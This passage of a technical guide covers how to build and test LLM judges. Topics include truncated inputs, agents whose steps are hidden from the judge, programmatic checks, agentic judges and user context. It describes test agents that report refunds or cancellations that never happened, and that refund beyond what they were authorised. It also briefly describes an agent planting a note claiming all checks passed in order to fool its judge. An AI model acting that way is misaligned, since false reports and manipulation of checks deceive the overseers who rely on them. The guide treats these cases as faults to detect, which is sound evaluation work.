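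| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 3,000 | 54.6 / 100.0 | 46.2 / 53.8 | 47.2 / 42.9 |

Accuracy was lower on the shortened prompts in 16 of the 18 comparisons. But the two figures in each comparison come from different examples, and long files may be harder to judge even in full. A cleaner experiment would give a judge the same example twice, once in full and once shortened. The judges also did poorly on prompts that fit, and Mittal and colleagues attribute much of the error to judges changing their choice when the two answers were swapped. Cutting the end of a prompt could make this worse, because whichever answer came second would lose text.

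The perfect score in the bottom row is suspicious. GRM-Gemma-2B was right on 60.8% of all completion examples, which implies that about 68 of the 500 needed shortening and that it got all of them right. The team had kept only cases where the developer chose the second completion. Shortening may have removed both completions and left the reward model with the same text twice. It would then give two equal scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would pick the same side every time, scoring either 100% or 0% on this data. A builder can check for this failure by counting how often two different answers receive exactly the same score.

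Ties of this kind are especially dangerous with reward models, which return a number for any text. A standard reward model computes its score at the last token, so if software cuts off the end of a long input, the model scores an unfinished answer or even just the user's question. Cutting off the beginning instead (left truncation) preserves the answer but may remove the user's first message and facts in it, such as the purchase date.

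### Whether judges notice that an answer is incomplete

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports how five judges scored answers that had hit their generation limit. The team fine-tuned two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students, training three versions of each on different amounts of data. Every version answered the same 200 test scenarios, with a limit of 1,536 tokens per answer, three times the median length of a training answer. Of the 1,200 answers, 35 hit the limit, all from two of the Qwen versions.

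All five judges scored these 35 truncated answers lower on following instructions than the other 365 answers from the same two versions, by 0.17 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four judges also scored them much lower on relevance, while the fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, gave both groups nearly the same score (0.979 against 0.992). On completeness, GPT-6.1 Sol scored the truncated answers slightly higher (0.807 against 0.781), and the other four judges scored them 0.02 to 0.05 lower.

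DeShong and colleagues are too harsh in calling GPT-6.1 Sol's result a failure on the grounds that a truncated answer should not look more complete. Nearly all of the truncated answers contained repeated, unrelated or invented text after the coaching feedback, so the feedback itself may have been complete. The judges scored completeness by looking for the key points of a reference answer, which the extra text would not remove. With only 35 answers, a difference of 0.026 could also be due to chance.

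These answers needed a different repair than an answer cut off in the middle of a sensible sentence. The model was failing to stop, so a higher limit would probably have produced more nonsense. The last few lines of a truncated answer usually show which problem it has. The low grade is deserved if those lines are repetitive or off topic, but the limit may be too low if they still add to the answer.

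The truncated answers also affected the comparison between the two coaching models. With all answers included, the two local judges that had passed the team's screening found a clear difference in 2 of 14 comparisons, both in favour of Granite. When the team left out Qwen's truncated answers, neither judge found a clear difference in any comparison. Leaving them out shows how the models compare when Qwen stops normally, but it also ignores failures that only Qwen had, since none of Granite's answers were truncated. For a product with this limit, the comparison that includes all the answers is the right one.

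Judges do better when they can also see the complete version. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, cut 25 answers at sentence ends, from an average of 485 words to 182. Five judges then compared each shortened answer with its original and chose the original in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt.

A preference for long answers could produce the same result. Soumik therefore also had the judges compare 50 short answers with padded versions that added words but no facts. Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer the longer version, so length could explain their success on the shortened answers. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version and GPT-4o had almost no preference, yet with the same basic prompt they chose the complete answer in 100% and 96% of pairs, respectively, so they were evidently responding to something other than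 length. The complete answer always came first, but the judges showed almost no preference for the first position when both answers were identical.

The side-by-side test is much easier than the task most judges face, because the original shows exactly which points the shortened answer lacks. A judge that sees only the shortened answer has to work out what a complete one would have contained. If the cut falls at the end of a sentence, the same 182 words could be a deliberately brief answer or the first part of a long one. Success on pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge would notice truncation in a single answer.

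When text is cut off, a judge's ability to recognise the more complete answer can even cause errors. Suppose the judging software cuts answers off after 500 characters and compares a 450-character reply with a 900-character one. Only the long reply loses text, and a careful judge may mark it down for stopping early. The user received both replies in full, so the judge would be penalising the better answer for a fault in the software.

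### What is missing matters as much as how much

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) compares two ways of shortening the same text. The experiment tested models that answer questions rather than judges, but a judge also has to find the relevant facts in a long input. One of the benchmarks, BABILong, hides simple facts about people, places and objects in passages from books and asks, for example, where somebody is. The software either removed the middle of the prompt or kept every relevant fact and removed only the surrounding book text. The table shows the share of 240 questions that each model answered correctly. The ranges in the second column cover two runs with the full text.

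| Model | Full text | 25% kept, middle removed | 25% kept, only book text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92–93% | 31% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72–73% | 28% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 6% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 scored 31% on the text with its middle removed and 95% on the carefully shortened text, although both versions aimed for the same length. Removing the middle kept all the relevant facts in fewer than 1% of cases. The two weaker models did better on the carefully shortened text than on the full text, presumably because they had less to search through.

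A builder can rarely shorten a judge's input this cleanly. Arjmandi could tell from the benchmark's structure which sentences mattered. With real documents, the software has to predict which ones matter, and an error can remove the clause that decides the grade. Even in the experiment, careful selection did not always work. On a benchmark where the task is to return a particular earlier reply from a long conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the software had kept that reply.

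For some rubric items, none of the agent's text can be removed. A judge needs everything the agent wrote to check whether the agent was polite throughout, though it may need only the policy, the purchase date and the reply to check whether the agent applied the refund policy.

### A procedure for finding and repairing cuts

1. **Count tokens before each call.** Add up the instructions, rubric, question, source material, reference and answer, and leave room for the verdict. Suppose a judge has a window of 8,192 tokens, the input takes 6,400 and the verdict needs 500. The total of 6,900 fits. If the input figure is only an estimate, a margin is necessary. The financial-regulation study now adds 25%, which here would raise the total to 8,500, so the builder would need an exact count or a larger window. Its software also checks every prompt individually, and all 4,128 fitted.

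2. **Record where text could have gone missing.** Store the full answer, its finish reason and its length, and compare that length with what the judge received. To choose a generation limit, try several on a small sample. The financial-regulation team tested 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on 24 questions per model, and on average 1.1%, 0.4% and 0.0% of answers hit the limit.

3. **Mark every cut that remains.** A note in the prompt might read: "The grading software removed 412 words here. The user received the full answer." Without it, the judge can't tell a software cut from an answer that really ended there. The output format also needs an option such as "Unknown" for rubric items that depend on the missing words.

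4. **Shorten the answer last, and keep its end.** Remove repeated boilerplate and documents unrelated to the rubric item first, or grade one item at a time with only the material it needs. If the answer itself is still too long, keep the beginning and the end, because many answers state their result last. Then check whether the missing part could change the grade. A rude remark in the visible text fails a politeness item whatever the rest contains, but a polite beginning and end do not establish that the middle was polite.

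5. **Judge every affected answer again, including those that passed.** If the financial-regulation team had revisited only the answers marked incorrect, it would have found the 19 verdicts that became correct and missed the 33 that went the other way. A net loss of 14 correct verdicts would have looked like a gain of 19. Judging some unaffected answers again as well shows how many verdicts change for no particular reason.

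The last step is a truncation audit, which estimates how much the cuts moved the overall result. Let t be the share of answers with missing text, p_full the pass rate of the complete answers and p_cut the pass rate of the truncated ones. The overall pass rate is

(1 − t) × p_full + t × p_cut,

so it falls short of the pass rate of the complete answers by

t × (p_full − p_cut).

Suppose 120 of 1,000 support replies hit the generation limit. The complete replies pass 75% of the time and the truncated ones 30%. The overall pass rate is 69.6%, and the audit gives the gap between that and the rate for complete replies as 0.12 × 0.45, or 5.4 points.

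Truncation may not account for all of those 5.4 points, because difficult requests may also get longer replies. To separate the two effects, the builder can raise the limit and generate the 120 replies again. If 70% of them now pass, the overall pass rate rises to 74.4%, so the limit accounted for 4.8 of the 5.4 points and harder requests for the other 0.6. If the judge's input was cut instead, the builder restores the missing text and has the judge grade the same replies again.

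The same arithmetic works for average scores. In the dental study, 35 of the 400 answers from the two affected versions hit the limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave them 0.271 for following instructions and gave the rest 0.955, so they lowered the average by 0.0875 × 0.684, or 0.06. In GPT-6.1 Sol's completeness scores, the truncated answers raised the average by 0.002. The audit should cover each model and each criterion separately, since a combined figure would hide that all the truncated answers came from Qwen. If the scores also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the same gaps affect what the model learns.

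A result near zero can also hide errors that cancel out, as they largely did in the financial-regulation study, so the builder should report how many verdicts changed, and in which direction, next to the audit figure. If the full text of some answers no longer exists, the builder should count those answers separately as ungraded.

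## Grade an agent when its steps or results are hidden

Many judges see only an agent's reply, not its steps or their results, such as a payment in the shop's database. Suppose the support agent writes to the headphone customer, "I have refunded your purchase in full." The reply could be the same whether the agent confirmed that she was eligible, skipped that check, refunded the wrong amount or issued no refund.

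As with the missing purchase date, no judge can tell these cases apart from the reply alone. Let W(r) be everything the judge receives from run r, and suppose a fault turns a clean run r₀ into a faulty run r₁ without changing any of it, so that W(r₁) = W(r₀). The verdict depends only on what the judge receives, so

P(flag | r₁) = P(flag | W(r₁))

= P(flag | W(r₀)) = P(flag | r₀).

The judge flags the faulty run exactly as often as the clean one unless it gets more information, for example by querying the payment database.

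### What a judge catches from the reply alone

A judge can still appear to detect such faults. Mohammadi showed this with the simulated support desk described earlier. A script that always follows the procedure produced the clean runs. Software then made each faulty run by changing one step of a clean run and replaying the result, so every faulty run has a clean counterpart and nobody had to label the runs by hand. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults.

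Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, judged all 400 runs in two setups. In one, it received only the request and the reply, and its prompt said that being unable to see the steps is not evidence of a failure. In the other, it received every step and had to check each one against the procedure. The table shows how often it flagged a run as faulty.

| Fault | Reply changes? | Judge with reply only | Judge with all steps |
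|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
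| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge flagged 76% of wrong refunds, but it could not have detected any of them. It tended to flag replies that reported a refund. Among clean runs, it flagged 23 of the 34 that ended in a refund and only 10 of the 66 that ended with the agent passing the case to a person. The two refund faults can occur only where a refund is due, so their flag rates were high.

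When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same prompts but a newer version of the software that runs the model, the rates for the four invisible faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%.

Comparing each faulty run with its own clean counterpart removes this illusion. Mohammadi calls the measure paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean counterparts flagged.

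The reply-only judge flagged all 50 runs that stopped early, but it also flagged 17 of their clean counterparts, so its paired discrimination is (50 − 17) / 50, or 0.66. For invented promises, it flagged 25 faulty runs and 17 clean counterparts, which gives 0.16. Its paired discrimination is exactly 0 for each of the four invisible faults, and 0.16 across all 251 pairs in which it graded both runs.

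Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate is a weaker correction. The judge flagged 61% of all faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, but much of that 28-point gap arose because refund cases were more common among the faulty runs. Grouping faults by severity doesn't help either. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome, such as a wrong refund, but paired discrimination on this group was only 0.39. It flagged 45% of the faults that left the outcome correct, with paired discrimination of only 0.05.

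A builder can run the same test on a real product by taking runs that people have confirmed as correct, inserting one fault into a copy of each, and having the judge grade both versions. If the fault doesn't change the judge's input, paired discrimination will be zero, so the builder can work on better logging without running the test.

### Why most of the flags would be false alarms

Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are faulty. It depends heavily on how common faults are. Let π be the share of runs that are faulty, r the share of faulty runs the judge flags, and f the share of clean runs it flags. Then

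precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f).

Three-quarters of the runs in the test set were faulty, and the reply-only judge's precision there was 85%. If only 5% of a real agent's runs were faulty, the same flag rates would give

0.05 × 0.613 / (0.05 × 0.613 + 0.95 × 0.330) = 0.031 / 0.344 ≈ 9%.

Out of 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty ones and 314 of the 950 clean ones, so a reviewer would have to open 345 cases to find 31 faults. Picking cases at random would give a precision of 5%, and the formula shows that a judge that can't tell faulty runs from clean ones (r = f) does no better.

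The step-reading judge flagged 86% of faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones, so its estimated precision is 100% however rare faults are. But 100 clean runs are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate still reaches 3.6%, and at that rate precision would be about 55% if 5% of runs were faulty. Lowering the upper limit to 0.5% would take about 740 clean runs without a false alarm, which would put precision at 90% or more at the same fault rate.

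### A judge can see the evidence and still not use it

The judge that received every step caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. It could see each promise, and the prompt required that the agent's observations support every claim in the reply.

One reply, for example, ended by telling the customer that the agent had also cancelled a linked subscription, though no tool result mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 39 of the 41 misses, the judge discussed the reply in its explanation, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. Eight of the nine successes came from one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a €10 voucher, which the judge flagged in all 8 runs that included it. It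 flagged the other three sentences once in 42 runs.

Asking the model three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the cost and did not help, because the model mostly missed the same things each time.

The judge's instructions also affected which faults it caught. In a follow-up experiment, the same model received every step, but its prompt asked only whether the reply was a good resolution. It still flagged every refund that had skipped the eligibility check or used the wrong amount, but it flagged only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. Its paired discrimination on the invisible faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Telling the model to check each step without showing it the steps did not help. A judge needs both the log and instructions on what to look for in it.

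A small model may be unable to do this task. Llama-3.1-8B, with the step-checking prompt, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, the highest detection rate of any judge in the study, but it also flagged every clean run.

Apart from the mathematical limit, these results are too narrow to generalise far, because they come from two small models, one simulated desk and scripted faults, with a single error per run. Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5-14B act as the agent in 60 cases. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of those runs, all early stops. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 scripted early stops. The runs it missed ended with replies that read like a resolution, which the scripted early stops never did. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs the checker had passed, while the step-checking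 judge flagged 4.

### Make a long record easier to check

Many agents work through a screen, and their logs are mostly screenshots. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Showing a judge up to 48 screenshots instead of just the last one raised its accuracy by about 2 to 7 points, depending on the model. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 90.8%.

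More images are not always better. When the team held the total number of pixels constant, GPT-5-mini scored 90.3% with 12 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.7% with 192 tiny ones. More elaborate judging methods did not reliably help either. A simple prompt with sampled screenshots matched or beat most of the purpose-built methods. With GPT-5-mini, it used 3,500 tokens per run, while one of the methods with the closest scores used 21,900.

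Another option is to split the work into stages. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checked whether web agents had seen the information in their answers. One agent, asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout, answered that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition. But the agent had only reached a page of loosely related search results, which didn't contain that claim.

To catch such cases, a judge model first lists the text and visual details in the screenshots, then checks whether items on the list support each claim in the answer. With this method, the judge agreed with human labels 89–97% of the time, compared with 58–72% when it worked directly from the screenshots. The list can omit evidence, however. In one case, it left out the visual details in a product photo that supported the agent's answer.

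The same approach could help with invented promises. One call would list the factual claims in the reply, and another would look for a tool result that supports each one. The claim "I have cancelled your subscription" would then need a matching cancellation in the log. Mohammadi did not test this kind of separate check, so a builder should measure its paired discrimination before relying on it.

### Check the result with code

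Some results do not appear in any screenshot. Wang and colleagues examined 48 runs that at least four of five judging methods misjudged when run with GPT-5-mini. In seven, the agent had changed something not visible on the screen. The direct remedy is to read the application's state.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each task has about seven programmatic checks, which read saved files, settings or databases after the agent has finished. On 120 completed runs labelled by people, the programmatic checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 (94%) and an AI judge agreed on 95 (79%). The AI judge did worse even though it read the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the most relevant screenshots and could request more.

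The judge's errors often involved small visual differences. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or apply formatting to the wrong selection. The screen looks nearly right, but the saved file shows the mistake. The gap was small on individual checklist items (97.3% against 92.2%), but it widens for whole tasks because one wrong item can reverse the verdict.

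The comparison somewhat favours code, because the team left out 17 tasks with requirements that code could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. The code also needed debugging, as its agreement with people on the 120 runs was only 85% at first. To find bugs, the team ran an agent on 450 easy tasks and compared the code's verdicts with an AI evaluator's. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of these. Automated repairs fixed 68 of the 76, and agreement with people rose to 94%. An AI judge that is less accurate than the code can therefore help find mistakes in it.

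Checking only the final state doesn't show how the agent got there. In Mohammadi's test, 175 of the 300 faults left the correct refund or escalation in place, so this check would pass all of them. Code can also check the log. Eight simple rules, such as "no refund without a passed eligibility check", caught every fault of four types with no false alarms on clean runs, but they missed the redundant lookups and the invented promises.

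Rules can also be too strict. A further rule requiring the exact order of steps in the script caught all the redundant lookups. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 model-driven runs that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated the same case more than once. Before adding such a rule, the builder has to decide whether these deviations are faults.

Different rubric items therefore need different evidence:

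| Rubric item | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The reply was polite | The full reply |
| The agent refunded the authorised amount | The eligibility result and the payment record |
| The agent confirmed eligibility before refunding | Tool calls and their results, in order |
| The reply claimed only what had happened | The reply, the tool results and the final state |

Code should check every item it can, because it takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. An AI judge can then focus on the items that require interpretation.

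### Let the judge gather evidence itself

Writing checks for every task is expensive, and some tasks are too varied for it. The alternative is a judge that can open files, query databases or operate the application. You and colleagues call this Agent-as-a-Judge and describe it as a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), v = g(s_T).

At step t, the judge uses its policy π and the information it has gathered, sₜ, to choose a check aₜ. The check returns an observation oₜ, which the function u adds to that information. After the last step T, the function g turns the gathered information into a verdict v. In the refund case, s₀ contains the request and the reply, a₀ might be a query to the payment system, and o₀ might be "no refund on this order". Two runs with identical replies can now receive different verdicts if their checks return different observations.

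Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRORE*, tested such a system on more than 3,000 runs by phone agents. A general model reads the original task and writes a small inspection task, which a second agent carries out on the phone. If the original task was to take two photos, the second agent opens the gallery and looks for two new ones. The general model then compares the two agents' records. Checking a task is usually easier than doing it. On one benchmark, the same agent completed 67% of the inspection tasks, with an average of 6 steps, and 54% of the original tasks, with an average of 15.

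The system's verdicts were right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that read only the recorded run. It cost 6.3 cents per run instead of 1.7. For every 100 runs, the builder pays an extra $4.60 and avoids about 5.3 wrong verdicts, or roughly 87 cents per avoided error. At the $1 per wrong verdict assumed for the shop earlier, inspecting every run would barely pay for itself. Inspecting only the runs whose verdict depends on hidden state would save more.

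A breakdown of the system shows that the kind of inspection matters. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Version | Correct | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 88.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Inspection with a generic request | 89.5 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Inspection with a specific task | 91.4 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Also compares claims from both agents | 93.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Also repeats the inspection | 94.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

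The generic request barely changed overall accuracy, because it replaced false passes with false rejections. The false rejections probably occurred because the second agent failed to find the evidence and the judge took this as proof that the task had failed. The percentages move in steps of about 0.9, which suggests a sample of about 115 runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

The choice of inspecting agent mattered more. With three of the five agents Dai and colleagues tried, accuracy was between 85.7% and 88.3%, below the 88.8% the system achieved without inspection. An inspection should therefore return one of three results: evidence found, evidence absent after a completed check, or check not completed. Only a completed check should count against the agent being graded.

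*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tools help a judge across 155 tasks and 516 runs. The tasks involve files, databases, office software and web search. For all but the web search tasks, the researchers replayed each agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the judge explore it. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

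| Judge model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points to each model's score. But Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without tools than GPT-5-mini did with them, so a stronger model can sometimes make up for missing access when the recorded run contains enough clues. These models are no longer the best available, and the gain may differ for current ones.

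The effect of tools also varied by judge and task, which the average doesn't show. With tools, DeepSeek wrongly rejected 9% of successful runs on file tasks, down from 30%, but it still wrongly passed about 50% of failed runs. On spreadsheet tasks, the share of failed runs that GPT-5-mini wrongly passed fell from 37% to 9%. In an additional test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for judging file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools. A builder who mainly wants to catch failures should therefore measure wrongly passed runs separately for each kind of task.

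Most of DeepSeek's remaining errors came from mishandling evidence it had already gathered. On file tasks, it misread what a tool returned in about 56% of its errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 37%. One task required the agent to move every file with duplicate content into a separate folder. DeepSeek found that one copy from each pair was still in the original folder and recognised that a strict reading of the task ruled this out, but it passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation defensible. A clearer rubric would have helped more in this case than another tool call.

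Gathering evidence also helps little when nothing relevant is hidden. You et al. compared agentic judges with ordinary reasoning reward models on benchmarks of fixed answer pairs and found no consistent advantage. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary model 67.7%.

### Limit what the judge can change

A judge that can act in an environment can also damage it. Dai and colleagues' inspecting agent works on the same phone state it examines, and a stray tap could save or delete something. Dai and colleagues therefore instruct the judge to discard any evidence that the inspecting agent created. Read-only access, or a copy of the environment made when the graded agent finishes, is safer. A copy also excludes later changes. If a staff member corrects a refund an hour later, a judge that queries the live database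 may credit the graded agent with the correction.

You et al. also warn about prompt injection, in which a file or web page contains instructions aimed at the model that reads it. An agent could leave such text in its own output, for example a note stating that all checks have passed. The judge should treat everything it finds as evidence to assess, and give more weight to records the agent cannot edit, such as the payment provider's log, than to the agent's own summary.

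Each additional check adds cost and delay, particularly when it depends on the result of another. The builder should limit the number of checks and say what happens when the judge reaches that limit. If the log no longer exists and the environment can't be restored, the judge can still grade items that depend only on the reply, such as politeness. It should return "Unknown" for an item such as "the agent confirmed eligibility before refunding", however trustworthy the reply sounds.

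## Grade when the user's purpose and circumstances are unknown

A judge can have the complete answer and a full log and still not know who asked the question or why. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang et al., 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but would be unacceptable for someone with certain health conditions.

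Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers. Answer A lists only the benefits of coffee. Answer B lists fewer benefits but tells people with high blood pressure to be careful. An expert who knew the asker might score the answers like this:

| Asker | Share of askers | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant condition | 80% | 8 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 20% | 2 | 8 |

Answer A is slightly better for most askers and much worse for the rest. In the refund case, the purchase date was a single fact, probably on record. But a benchmark question often represents everyone who might ask it, so the judge has no individual's purpose or circumstances to look up.

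### What changes when the judge knows the user

Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, allowing more than one label per query. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then each judged whether each query needed more context. All three agreed that 1,881 of the queries (53%) did.

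For each of these queries, the models invented about nine follow-up questions, such as "Do you have hypertension?", and a set of possible answers to each, such as "Yes". People checked a sample covering 154 queries and considered 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic. GPT-4o then created one invented user per query by picking one answer to each question.

The team compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the answering models nor the raters received the invented context. In the second, only the raters received it, and in the third, both did. For each pair and setting, three people rated each of 100 comparisons. Five AI raters judged all the queries, and no model rated its own answers. The table shows each model's win percentage within its pair, with ties left out.

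| Models and raters | Neither informed | Only raters informed | Both informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash, AI raters | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash, people | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B, AI raters | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B, people | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large, AI raters | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |
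| Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large, people | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

The answers are the same in the first two settings, so any change comes from informing the raters. Informing AI raters raised GPT-4o's win rate from 39% to 54% and changed the leader in all three pairs, although one pair had been nearly tied. Among human raters, GPT-4o's win rate rose only from 40% to 41%, and the leader stayed the same in every pair. Each human percentage comes from fewer than 100 comparisons, so the study could have missed a real shift of 10 points.

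Comparing the second and third settings shows the effect of also telling the answering models about the user. GPT-4o gained another 14 points among AI raters and 12 among people. In the other two pairs, the first-named model gained 17 to 30 points among AI raters and 10 to 13 among people. The third setting therefore measures how well a model adapts to a user it has been told about. A builder who wants to know which model answers the bare question better should not use it.

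Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI raters magnify small differences between answers by checking whether each one meets the stated conditions. Consistent with this, AI raters declared ties in 6–8% of cases without context and in less than 1% with it, while people given the context still declared ties in 9–20% of cases.

Informed AI raters also agreed with one another more often, by 3 to 11 points. That doesn't prove their verdicts were more accurate, because raters who work from the same list of conditions will tend to agree even if nobody who would ask the question fits those conditions.

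All of these models date from 2024. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered general questions about health and personal finance. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a profile.

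Without a user profile, o3 rated the answers about 5, or "safe". With a profile, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for high-vulnerability users and 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability users. If the ratings with profiles are right, the judge without a profile was far too lenient for high-vulnerability users and slightly too strict for some low-vulnerability users.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues gave the answering model up to five facts about the user in the question. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating o3 gave without a profile. The judge had 14 facts about each user, so it may have marked answers down for leaving out details the model never received. Such a score measures how safe the answer is for that user, but it doesn't measure whether the model responded sensibly to the information it had.

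No experts checked o3's ratings. A profile full of serious problems might also make a judge more cautious about any answer, including a good one. Rating answers that experts had written for these users would test this.

### Judges do not always use the context they receive

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a direct test of whether context affects a judge's choice. Each example has one request, two answers and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which answer is better. In one example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer that stresses nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, while the one that stresses the economics of the food industry is better for a business competition.

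A judge that ignores the context picks the same answer both times, so it is right half the time. The team supplied the context either as a short criterion, such as "considers the economic impact", or as a scenario that described the user's situation and left the judge to work out what mattered. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
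| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same reward model, fine-tuned on such pairs | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

The three judges without special training did 11 to 15 points worse with scenarios than with criteria. A builder who knows the user's situation should therefore turn it into an explicit criterion before the judge compares the answers. For the coffee question, "The asker has high blood pressure" would become "The answer warns people with high blood pressure". The test cases were easy because GPT-4 Turbo had written them to have a clear answer once the context was known. People chose correctly in at least 95% of a small sample.

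Judges followed the context less reliably when it contradicted their usual standard for quality. Pitis and colleagues told them to give poor answers higher ratings, which should have reversed most of their choices. On real conversations, GPT-4 Turbo still chose the answer that users had originally preferred in 39% of cases, and Llama 3 8B Instruct did so in 70%.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found a similar limit in 13 newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges classified user requests as safe or unsafe. One set of 194 English requests used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which the judges were unlikely to know. Another set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese often required local knowledge. Each judge received no explanation, the correct explanation, or an explanation from another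 request.

Correct explanations raised the judges' average F1 score on the new terms by 0.06, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse than it had without explanations. Correct explanations didn't consistently help on the multilingual set, probably because most judges already knew the local terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm on either set.

These explanations clarified what a request meant and never changed its correct label. A second experiment changed the safety policy itself, which is closer to changing a product's purpose. A journalism tool, for example, may need to allow discussion of violence that a general chatbot's policy restricts. One modified policy allowed any mention of self-harm and prohibited any mention of sexual content. Another prohibited even neutral information on sensitive subjects. On the multilingual set, the judges should have changed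 more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%.

The judges had understood the instructions. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most of them also correctly applied an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. They adapted poorly when a definition conflicted with their safety training. A builder with an unusual policy can try neutral labels, and should test the judge on cases where the new policy reverses the usual verdict. High accuracy under a standard policy doesn't show that a judge is following the policy, because these judges were about as accurate with no policy at all.

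### Predicting what a particular person would prefer

A description of the user may also contain too little information. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) note that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks they like. They gave models short, mostly demographic descriptions of real people and asked the models to predict each person's choice between two options. On survey questions about political and social issues, GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

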